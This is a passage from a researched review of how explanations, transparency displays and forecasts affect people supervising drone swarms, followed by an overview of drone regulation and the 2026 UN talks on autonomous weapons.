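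In the missions with a single event, more than 80% of participants looked at the video to check the drone's report or mentioned wanting to. When two drones reported events in missions 3 and 4, only about 20% said they had viewed both drones' videos. This suggests that people accepted some of the false reports because they ran out of time. A warning not to trust the drones would do little about that, but a layout that makes checking quicker might help.

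The viewers also couldn't intervene, whereas a supervisor in the valley could turn the camera, order another pass or call the drone off. An explanation that helps a viewer describe the mission afterwards may not change what a supervisor does.

The claim about automation bias is still plausible, though Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's own experiment doesn't establish it. They cite earlier research in which explanations increased people's trust in a system whether or not it was right.

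### Filtering messages from ten drones

Even when explanations are shorter, there is still one per drone, so software can also filter which ones reach the supervisor. Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues tested such a filter in simulated parcel deliveries in *Human-agent Explainability* (2020). Each drone gave its messages a priority, and an assistant program passed on only those above a threshold. A message such as "Package 4 is damaged" might get through, while one about a routine pick-up might not.

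The 27 participants were technology students. Eleven saw no explanations, eight saw all of them and eight saw the filtered ones. The group without explanations provides a comparison that the missions in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study did not. The final scene had ten drones and 16 packages. People who saw either kind of explanation rated their understanding at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who saw none, a statistically significant difference.

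The evidence for filtering was weaker. People who saw every message agreed more strongly that the final scene had too many details (a median of 3.5, compared with 2.5). But they also agreed more that one viewing was enough to understand the simulation, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Mualla and colleagues suggest that many explanations may simply make people feel more confident. The filter made the screen less tiring, but there is no sign that it improved understanding, and all the measures were the students' own ratings.

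A larger experiment, reported in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021), added some factual questions. Three groups of 30 volunteers watched the same deliveries online. The first group had a filter with a fixed threshold. The second had an adaptive filter, which removed more when many messages arrived together. The third had the adaptive filter and also received contrastive explanations when something unexpected happened. Instead of reading only that a drone was moving towards package 2, this group read that it was going there rather than to package 1 because another drone had delivered package 1.

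| Average answer | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own understanding, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Packages delivered (correct answer: 30) | 15.0 | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| Problems that occurred (correct answer: 12) | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Agreement that ten drones were *not* overwhelming, out of 5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The group with contrastive explanations gave significantly better ratings than the fixed-filter group on all six questions about understanding that Mualla and colleagues compared. Its ratings were not significantly better than those of the group with only the adaptive filter, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the contrast itself contributed. There was no significant gain in trust either.

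The estimates of packages and problems are more informative than the ratings because they have correct answers, but they may partly reflect which messages each filter let through. If the fixed filter removed the messages about seven problems, even an attentive viewer who relied on the text could report only five. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, although a supervisor who never hears about a problem is badly informed whatever the cause.

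Contrastive explanations are longer than plain ones, yet the group that received them did best, which suggests that shorter isn't always better. "Instead of package 1, because another drone delivered it" answers a question the viewer probably has, while a drone's heading and speed usually don't. On average, people in the best group still missed about a third of the problems, and all three groups found ten drones overwhelming.

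### Evidence from later studies

Few experiments address the wider question of how much a machine should reveal about its workings. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found 17 controlled studies in a systematic search of safety-critical fields for *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* reports an online search-and-rescue experiment with a single simulated robot. People understood the system better when the robot communicated with them, but adding explanations to its other messages brought no further significant gain. If explanations add little with one robot, a supervisor of several may do well with brief reports of what each is doing, at least until something unusual happens.

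More information can also make the work easier if people don't have to read it. In *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues (2024) had ten Swedish search-and-rescue professionals supervise simulated drones with and without a heatmap that coloured the search area by how likely the missing person was to be there. Participants reported a lower workload and more trust with the heatmap. The colours showed them when to watch closely, but didn't explain the drones' routes, since the drones flew a fixed sweep in both versions.

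Even these professionals answered only 54% of the awareness questions correctly. They scored 47% on comprehension, 53% on perception and 63% on projection. These levels are hard to compare because several projection questions were about what would happen next in the application rather than in the search.

*FleetScape* measured more directly how understanding changes with the number of drones. Six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. During pauses, with the display hidden, they had to say why each stopped drone had stopped. Their average score was 0.88 out of 1 with five drones, 0.56 with ten and 0.59 with 15. A status board had listed every drone's state and alerts, so the reasons were available, but the pilots evidently couldn't keep up with them. Their comprehension of overall mission progress also fell, from 0.85 to 0.71 and then 0.58. One pilot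 described repeatedly working through a mental checklist of coverage, sound alerts and batteries. The exact figures are uncertain because only six pilots took part, and the experiment didn't vary the explanations, so it doesn't show whether shorter ones would have helped.

Using senses other than sight may help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Their overall situation awareness was better with touch signals, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual signals alone, and their workload did not rise. The awareness scores came from a rating scale, so they show how aware people felt. These ratings are still useful, since *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* found that people's measured awareness influenced both how aware they felt and how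 well they did the task. But a vibration can only direct the supervisor to a particular drone, not show them an object such as a ball.

None of these later experiments compares short and detailed explanations again while keeping the events on the screen the same. They do support the suspicion that people lose track of reasons before they lose track of where the drones are. In *FleetScape*, scores for knowing which buildings had active drones rose from 0.65 to 0.80 as the fleet grew.

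### What to put on the screen

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend adapting the level of detail to the drone's confidence, what the screen already shows, and the harm a mistaken action could do. Starting to track a possible victim, for example, should get more explanation than flying lower because of rain. They also recommend leaving out operational details and using icons and animation instead of text where possible. Their best example is the blinking controller icon, with which all but one of the experts noticed the failing drone and said they would have taken manual control, though nobody saw a version without the icon.

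They also suggest limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information, because viewers correctly reported about four details on average, however many events there were. One event and one action for each of two drones would reach that limit. But the viewers were recalling details after a 90-second video, and a supervisor with a working display doesn't have to remember everything on it. Four is a sensible starting point for how many pieces of information to show at once, but it isn't a measured limit on what a display can hold.

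When several drones act together, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang would rank explanations by uncertainty and consequences, and accept that the supervisor may miss some minor ones. For uncertain decisions, they want the explanation to direct the supervisor to the video instead of just showing a confidence score. That advice is sound, but the supervisor should be able to check the image even when the drone's confidence is high. Showing a picture with every sighting of a person would take up more of the screen, but it would also let the supervisor check cases like the one where the drone identifies a ball as a person with 97% confidence.

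The recommendations differ from the group's earlier position. In 2020, Agrawal and colleagues called it critical to provide reasons for all decisions, though they expected drones to give explanations when a person asked. A display can meet both aims by showing the event, the action and the picture immediately, and the flight data on request.

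## Do explanations help a supervisor intervene at the right moment?

A supervisor can understand why drone 3 is following the ball and still call it back too late. They can also become so wary that they call drones away from real people. To test whether explanations improve interventions, researchers have to measure how many of the drones' wrong decisions the supervisor stops, how many right ones they stop by mistake, and how quickly they act. Few experiments have measured all three, and in several of the best-known experiments the participants only watched.

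### Measuring good interventions

Suppose a swarm makes 100 decisions during a search, and ten of them are wrong. Without explanations, the supervisor stops five of the wrong decisions and nine of the right ones. The designers then add fluent, confident explanations, and the supervisor stops three wrong decisions and three right ones.

By a simple count, the explanations have helped. The supervisor used to handle 86 decisions correctly, stopping five and leaving 81 alone, and now handles 90 correctly. But this is mostly because they accept more of everything. To separate this from real discernment, psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

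d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong decisions the supervisor stops, and F is the share of right decisions they stop. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. A supervisor who stops the same share of right and wrong decisions has a d′ of zero.

Without explanations, H is 50% and F is 10%, so d′ is 0 + 1.28 = 1.28. With the persuasive explanations, H is 30% and F is 3.3%, so d′ is −0.52 + 1.83 = 1.31, and the supervisor is hardly any better at telling wrong decisions from right ones. The last column below shows what a useful explanation might achieve.

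| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Useful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions stopped, out of 10 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Right decisions stopped, out of 90 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Decisions handled correctly | 86 | 90 | 94 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.31 | 2.54 |

Here persuasive explanations lead to two more missed errors and six fewer needless interventions, so they do harm on balance only if a missed error is more than three times as bad as a needless intervention. In the valley, a missed error might be less serious than a needless intervention, because the first could mean that a drone spends a few minutes on a ball, while the second could call a drone away from the hiker. But the designers could probably have got much the same result by telling the supervisor to intervene less often.

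A stop also has to come in time. If drone 3 can spend one minute on the ball and still finish its strip, a stop after 70 seconds leaves part of the strip unfinished. Average delays can mislead because they leave out the errors that nobody stopped. Suppose the supervisor without explanations stops the five errors after 5, 10, 15, 40 and 50 seconds, an average of 24 seconds. With persuasive explanations, they stop only the first three, and the average falls to 10 seconds. The supervisor seems faster only because they missed the harder cases. A better measure is the share of all errors stopped within 10 seconds, 30 seconds and a minute.

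### When people see more of the machine's reasoning

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which software recommends a plan for several uncrewed vehicles and a person accepts or rejects it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had each participant complete three blocks of eight missions. In every mission, the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Plan A was wrong in three of the eight missions because the software had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

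In one block, people saw only the plans. In another, they also saw the software's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. In the third, they also saw what the software was unsure of, such as how fog would affect speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, gives the results used in the table below. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates.

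| | Plans only | Plans and reasons | Plans, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances (right plan A followed) | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejections (wrong plan A refused) | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| d′ | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection both rose, so people became more discerning, not just more trusting. Response time and workload did not differ significantly between the three versions. The statement of uncertainty added little to correct acceptances but raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points, perhaps because people then knew which part of the plan to question.

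Adding information to an explanation can remove its benefit. Bhaskara describes an experiment in which people guided a convoy and software recommended a change of route because of dense fog. People who saw this reason wrongly accepted recommendations less often than those who saw no reason. The improvement disappeared when the message also gave the age of the fog report, which was ambiguous. In a second experiment, people had more information about their surroundings, and the software's reasons made little difference to how complacent they were.

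Explanations can also slow supervisors down. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used the same three steps in a simulated defence of a base. People made better decisions when they saw the reasons and uncertainties, and did not report a significantly higher workload, but they took longer to respond. A few extra seconds matter more when a drone is already flying the wrong way, though they hardly matter for a plan that takes ten minutes to carry out.

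### Fewer needless interventions, but no more errors caught

Later experiments at the University of Western Australia had less encouraging results when the advice was wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two vehicles in each of 120 missions. Software recommended one based on travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, but it sometimes overlooked a hazard such as a thunderstorm or miscalculated its effect.

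All participants saw the software's final scores. Half also saw a symbol for each hazard the software had counted, with the amount that hazard had added to or subtracted from the score. A person who saw a thunderstorm on the map but no matching symbol on the graph could tell that the software had missed it.

The fuller display cut the time people took to make correct decisions from 18 seconds to 13.5 and lowered their workload from 57.6 to 53.0 on a 100-point scale. In 94% of the cases where the recommendation was right, people using it accepted the recommendation and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate, compared with 88% for the plainer display. But they were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations.

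The software's reliability seems to have mattered. When the software was reliable in 65% of missions, people with the fuller display rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations. When it was reliable in 90% of missions, they rejected 65%, compared with 67% for people with the plainer display. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the extra information less closely once they had learned that the software was usually right. They didn't track eye movements, so they can't rule out that participants looked at the information but didn't understand it.

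*Adaptable Automation Transparency* pools six experiments of this kind by the same research group. On average, more transparency increased correct acceptances, raised d′, sped up correct decisions and reduced workload. It did not increase correct rejections, and it made people more inclined to agree with the software. In the valley, a supervisor with a more transparent display would be less likely to call a drone off the real hiker, but no more likely to call it off the ball.

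This is a real improvement, though not the one designers usually promise. It also shows why d′ alone isn't sufficient. The measure can rise because people stop fewer right decisions, even if they still miss every wrong decision they missed before.

#### Details on request

The same work casts doubt on the idea that supervisors will ask for details when they need them. In its two new experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could choose in some missions whether to see the fuller display. They chose it in 41% of missions on average, and a fifth of the students never chose it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they considered difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

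Letting people choose the display did not make their decisions more accurate than either fixed display did. The researchers had expected people to study information more carefully if they had requested it. This is another reason to show the supervisor the picture that reveals an error without requiring a request.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment, found that people made better use of the software's advice when they were shown more of its reasoning, but not when they were told how confident it was. The extra reasoning also made decisions faster when no confidence figure was shown, but not significantly faster when one was.

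*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people think harder when software gives them information without a recommendation. It found signs that they examined the information more closely, but the extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. So removing "possible person" from the message and leaving only the data probably wouldn't make a supervisor better at spotting balls.

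### What a check costs

Gegoff and colleagues interpret their results with models in which people look at information according to its expected value and the cost of getting it. A supervisor who thinks this way checks a decision if

e × k × L > t × a

where e is the chance that the decision is wrong and k is the share of errors that a check reveals. The other letters have the same meanings as in the rule for when to explain.

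Suppose an error loses 100 points, checking an explanation reveals 80% of errors, and each second of attention loses one point. If one decision in ten is wrong, a check saves an average of 8 points before accounting for the time it takes. Reading a paragraph for ten seconds would therefore lose more points than it saves, while looking at a picture for three seconds would be worthwhile. The picture helps because it is quicker to check, even if the paragraph contains the same information.

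If only one decision in a hundred is wrong, a check saves an average of 0.8 points, so even a three-second check takes too long. A sensible supervisor will stop checking, and the rare errors will get through. To be worthwhile, a check would have to take less than a second, which might be enough time to spot the error if a sharp picture of a ball appeared directly beside the words "possible person".

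This may explain part of the difference between the experiments. In the missions of Mercado and colleagues, the software was wrong three times out of eight, so checking it was well worth the effort. Their participants also had the outside information that the software lacked, and could compare it with the reasons on the screen. In the Australian experiments, participants who checked the software had to compare several hazards and often do some arithmetic. Gegoff and colleagues think decisions were faster in their study because it used icons and graphs, whereas earlier studies had mostly used text.

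Garlan's experiment with robot routes fits the same account. People were given a comparison with an alternative route, so they didn't have to find and evaluate one themselves and only had to decide whether they agreed with the trade-off. None of these experiments varied the effort a check required separately from its content, so the account remains an interpretation.

These studies also did not require people to notice when a decision needed attention, as a supervisor on the loop must, because the software prompted users with a question and waited for an answer. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite some evidence from other kinds of task, in which transparency helped operators start evasive manoeuvres sooner when their aircraft met a hazard.

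### A forecast that improves timing

Abioye and colleagues tested their forecast of when a swarm will finish under conditions closer to continuous supervision. The forecast does not explain why the drones act as they do.

Sixty people recruited online each ran two missions, one with the forecast and one without. They had six minutes and £2,000 to deliver 40 parcels using four to ten drones, and each added drone raised the running cost by more than the last. With the forecast, missions took an average of 314 seconds instead of 329, and people completed an average of 39.55 deliveries instead of 38.80. Both differences were statistically significant. The forecast did not measurably change average workload, which was 4.77 with it and 4.74 without it.

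The forecast brought small gains, about 5% in time and 2% in deliveries, because it changed when people deployed drones. People used slightly more drones with the forecast, an average of 6.10 instead of 5.79, though this difference could be due to chance. Multiplying drones by seconds gives roughly 1,900 drone-seconds in both versions, so the drones did about the same total amount of flying. Without the forecast, people started with fewer drones and ended with more, possibly because they realised late that they were running out of time.

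A forecast can therefore help a supervisor act sooner. In the valley, a supervisor who reads "strip 3 will finish four minutes late" could make a new plan while there is still enough battery to carry it out, but would not learn from the forecast that a ball is causing the delay.

Abioye and colleagues did not examine how the forecast's accuracy affected performance or trust. A supervisor who relies on an optimistic forecast might add drones later than one who has to keep track of the time.

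In a larger study, *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), the same group gave 180 participants a similar delivery task and again found better performance without a significant increase in workload. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but both studies tested forecasts, so they aren't evidence that giving supervisors reasons helps.

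### Explanations that come after the decision

In the COGLE (COmmon Ground Learning and Explanation) project, users had to decide which of two AI-controlled drones was better for a mission to deliver supplies to field units in mountains. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes three kinds of explanation. The first was a short comparison of what each drone did on the mission. The second gave reasons based on the drone's strengths and weaknesses, which the researchers had found by changing missions and seeing how the drones' behaviour changed. The third was a map that highlighted where the flight was risky.

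In a user study, explanations given after people made their choice had only a small effect on whether they learned to pick the better drone by themselves. Stefik and colleagues concluded that people would benefit more from explanations before they decide, at least when terrain, route and mission goals combine in many ways.

That conclusion is a proposal, since the study didn't compare explanations given before the decision with those given after it. The result still casts some doubt on the view in the National Academies report that explanations help mainly by preparing people for later missions. If people learn little from explanations of a choice between two drones, they may not learn much from a debriefing about twenty either. However, an explanation that arrives before the decision has to compete for the supervisor's attention with everything else on the screen.

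### Better pictures in a search

If evidence that takes little effort to use helps supervisors, better pictures should improve a search. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2023), with 120 people who supervised simulated drones in two eight-minute searches. The drones sent back blurred pictures, and the participants decided whether each one showed a casualty. One group could also request a sharper picture, but a drone then had to fly out from base to take it.

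The study concludes that access to better pictures raised trust and workload but left performance about the same. The detailed counts are more favourable:

| | Blurred pictures only | Sharper pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures classified | 720 | 656 |
| Classified correctly | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Casualties dismissed as something else | 83 | 49 |
| Other objects taken for casualties | 113 | 37 |

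People with access to sharper pictures made less than half as many mistakes. The conclusion that the groups performed equally well is based partly on a combined score that weighted speed twice as heavily as accuracy. It is also based on the share of all casualties that people identified. That share did not differ significantly between the groups because people who waited for sharper pictures assessed fewer casualties.

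Whether that counts as equal performance depends on what happens after the eight minutes. An unopened picture of a casualty is still in the queue, but one the supervisor has dismissed may never get a second look. False sightings also matter, because 113 of them would send ground teams to far more trees and animals than 37 would.

People requested a sharper picture for 47% of their classifications. They were right in 88% of those cases and in 86% of the rest, which suggests that they mostly asked when they were unsure, and that the new picture helped them classify difficult cases as accurately as easy ones. The Australian students also asked for more information when a mission looked difficult, but it had no measurable benefit, possibly because they received more detail about the software's calculation, while a sharper picture shows the object itself.

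The requests helped, but each one occupied a drone, which an ordinary explanation doesn't do. For the ball, drone 3 is already there and could send a sharper picture within seconds.

### Stepping in too early

A supervisor can also intervene too soon, for example while a swarm is still settling after its last order. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied when people intervene, using one simulated robot exploring tunnels. Of their 27 participants, 11 were novices, 11 had moderate experience of robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same recordings of the robot in four tunnels and could intervene once in each by giving it a new point to head for. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

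Novices intervened earliest, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to free itself. When novices intervened, the robot did not cover a significantly different amount of area than it did alone, while the other two groups improved on the robot's own performance. In one tunnel, the robot did better without any human help. It ran into no serious trouble until late in the mission, and most people intervened before then.

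The novices were also about as confident as the experts. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average and the experts at 6.8, while people with moderate experience averaged 4.2. Only 19 people gave these ratings. The study included five experts and used one robot, so it can't show how much experience a swarm supervisor needs. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

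This experiment did not include explanations, but it suggests that they could discourage unnecessary interventions as well as help supervisors catch errors. A message such as "Stuck, trying another route for 20 seconds" might persuade a novice to wait. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask when it needed help, and novices preferred this most strongly. But such a message would encourage people to wait even when the robot was not about to free itself, so researchers would have to count the cases in which people waited too long as well as those in which they stopped interfering unnecessarily.

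### How to test an arrangement

Researchers have rarely tested explanations on people who supervise a swarm and can intervene. In *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems*, Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center searched one large database and found only eight publications on explainable decisions in drone swarm operations. They propose a planner whose readable "if-then" rules produce both the decision and its explanation. They plan to simulate search missions with failing sensors, lost drones and unexpected obstacles, compare the planner with one that learns without such rules, and ask whether operators understand why the plan changed. To learn whether understanding leads to better interventions, they would also have to record what the operators do.

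For the four drones in the valley, a test could begin with a list of faults to inject. The hazard analysis by Vierhauser and colleagues offers a starting point because it covers errors in the interaction as well as in the drones. Some suitable faults are:

- The software reports a ball as a person with 97% confidence.
- A drone flies past a real person without reporting anything.
- Two drones search the same strip because one has an old map.
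- The screen shows "resume search" as done, but the order never reached the drone.

Fuzz testing can add cases that nobody thought of. Software generates many unusual or badly timed inputs and records which ones cause trouble. For a swarm, it could send an override just as a drone changes its plan, give two contradictory orders within a second, or direct a command to the wrong drone. Most of these runs need only a simulated supervisor. But Ashcraft's experience with simulated input showed that people behave differently, so the most troublesome cases should go into a trial with real participants.

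#### Which versions to compare

The trial needs a version without explanations, which the study with the ball lacked. A good set of versions would be an alert alone, an alert with a picture, and an alert with a picture and a reason. Comparing the first two shows what the picture adds, and comparing the last two shows what the reason adds. Everyone should see the same faults at the same moments, because otherwise differences in the faults could explain differences in the results.

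For every decision, the researchers should record whether the swarm was right, whether the supervisor intervened, and after how many seconds. They should set the deadline for each fault beforehand, such as one minute for the ball, and count later stops as misses. They should also record what the supervisor did instead, because a person can rightly reject a plan and then choose a worse one. Finally, they should record the outcome of the whole search, because a supervisor who checks every picture carefully may leave half of them unopened.

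A drone trial should vary the number of drones, for instance between four, eight and 16, because an explanation that helps with four may go unread with 16. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, designed two experiments around the number of machines, their type and their transparency. As the swarm grows, each drone should keep producing decisions at the same rate, because if the total number of decisions stayed fixed, the extra drones would add little to the supervisor's work.

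#### How many people, and how many faults

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors stopped from 50% to 70%, researchers need about 93 wrong decisions in each version. That number assumes independent responses, but one person's responses resemble one another. If each participant faces ten wrong decisions and the correlation between their responses is a modest 0.2, each version needs about 260 wrong decisions, or 26 people. Three versions and three swarm sizes make nine combinations, so using a separate group for each would take 234 people. Having each person supervise all three swarm sizes, in varying order, would reduce this considerably.

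Ten faults in 100 decisions may also make people unusually watchful. In Gegoff and colleagues' study, participants caught fewer errors with the fuller display when the software was more reliable, and a good swarm might be even more reliable. Some participants should therefore supervise a long, uneventful mission with a single fault near the end. Each of them would see only one wrong decision, so this part of the test needs about 93 people for each version.

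## What do the rules demand of the supervisor, and can one person meet them?

In the United States, the federal rules for small civilian drones, known as Part 107, let each person fly only one at a time, so a team would need permission to test one supervisor with four drones in a real valley. Rules for weapons set no maximum number of drones per person. Governments argue instead about what a person must be able to judge, limit and stop.

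### One drone per person, unless the regulator agrees

Section 107.35 forbids anyone to handle the controls, or to act as remote pilot in command or visual observer, for "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time". Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the limit still applies when flight is automated, so a person supervising four drones is in command of all four even if they never touch a control.

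Swarm flights are possible with a waiver, according to *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, a lawyer's commentary from Rupprecht Law. The FAA grants a waiver if it finds that the flight can be safe under the waiver's terms, and it can add conditions. There is no fixed ratio of drones to people, so each applicant has to make a safety case for a particular operation. Light shows often fly under these waivers, but they are a weak precedent for a search because search drones choose their own paths.

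The search would probably need a second waiver, because the drones disappear behind ridges. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly out of sight, which seriously limits their use in disasters that span dozens of miles.

The FAA proposed a separate set of rules for such flights, Part 108, in August 2025. It missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 set by President Trump's executive order (DroneXL, 2026). Congress's deadline is 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the final rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had held it since 10 July.

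The proposal suits on-the-loop supervision better than Part 107 does. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of an organisation's flights. Flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene when necessary, and one coordinator could watch several drones. The most contested provision would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. Ryan also mentions a GAO report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A helicopter crossing the valley could require all four drones to move at once, and the supervisor would have to deal with all four urgently.

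European Union rules sort flights by risk. A search by several drones beyond the pilot's sight would normally need authorisation from a national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. The EU's aviation safety agency publishes ready-made assessments for some flights beyond visual line of sight, but the basic one, PDRA-G01, is written for one drone per pilot. The EU defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot *cannot* intervene. By that definition, a swarm with a working override isn't autonomous, even if the pilot rarely uses it.

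### Human judgment in US weapons policy

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't apply to unarmed drones, so it wouldn't cover a military search swarm.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said no single level of judgment suits every situation. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains that the policy requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander could therefore exercise the required judgment before launch, and the person at the screen might contribute little.

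The directive does require that, after launch, a weapon complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised defensive weapons are exempt from this review, including those that protect crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Such attacks leave a supervisor the least time per decision. The exemption is easier to defend when the targets are incoming missiles, since those under attack could die while the weapon waits for a person to respond.

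### What the UN talks settled in 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and regulating their use, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported. The elements are not legally binding.

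An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what the experts were discussing. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it:

- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- They limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
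- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable itself.

In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered during the final week, Human Rights Watch supported a similar list and asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". When the chair later presented the adopted report at a preparatory meeting, the phrase used was "control and human judgment", according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). If the final wording follows that order, a government could argue that the control need not be human. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been deleted.

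The definition also affects how much a person must specify beforehand. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation the attackers have identified, from a general class of targets. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a class still counts as autonomous, even though a person chose the class.

The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s international law blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", raises a fair question. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) treats them as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

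The states met again in Geneva in November, and the conference ended on the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough.

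### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump described agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

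Two years earlier, by contrast, both governments stated in their written accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the commitment is much broader but gives a supervisor little guidance, because "involved" could mean approving every strike or choosing an area an hour beforehand.

### Where the EU's AI Act stops

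The EU's AI Act sets more detailed oversight duties. For high-risk systems, the people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a decision and stop the system. But the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so these duties don't apply to a purely military drone. If an army lends the same system to a civilian rescue service, the exclusion no longer covers that use.

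The duties don't apply straightforwardly to civilian drones either. For AI that is a safety component of a drone covered by EU aviation law, the Act leaves most of the detail to that law. Regulators must take the oversight requirements into account when they write new aviation rules. So a rescue team can't assume the Act itself guarantees its supervisor a usable override.

### Are limits set beforehand enough?

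On 4 September, Türkiye argued that the UN text should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase, and that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters a human has authorised. Russia also considers human control important, but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof, who co-wrote the UN swarm study, gave a practical argument for looking beyond the final moment before an attack. Armed forces already spread control over a long process in which planners, lawyers and commanders examine a target. They have more time and information than someone facing a countdown, so a rule that covers only the last few seconds could move the decision to the person least able to make it well.

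The main difficulty is that circumstances change after people set the limits. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object. The ICRC therefore wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Russia replies that existing humanitarian law already applies in full and that it sees no convincing case for more prohibitions. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm.

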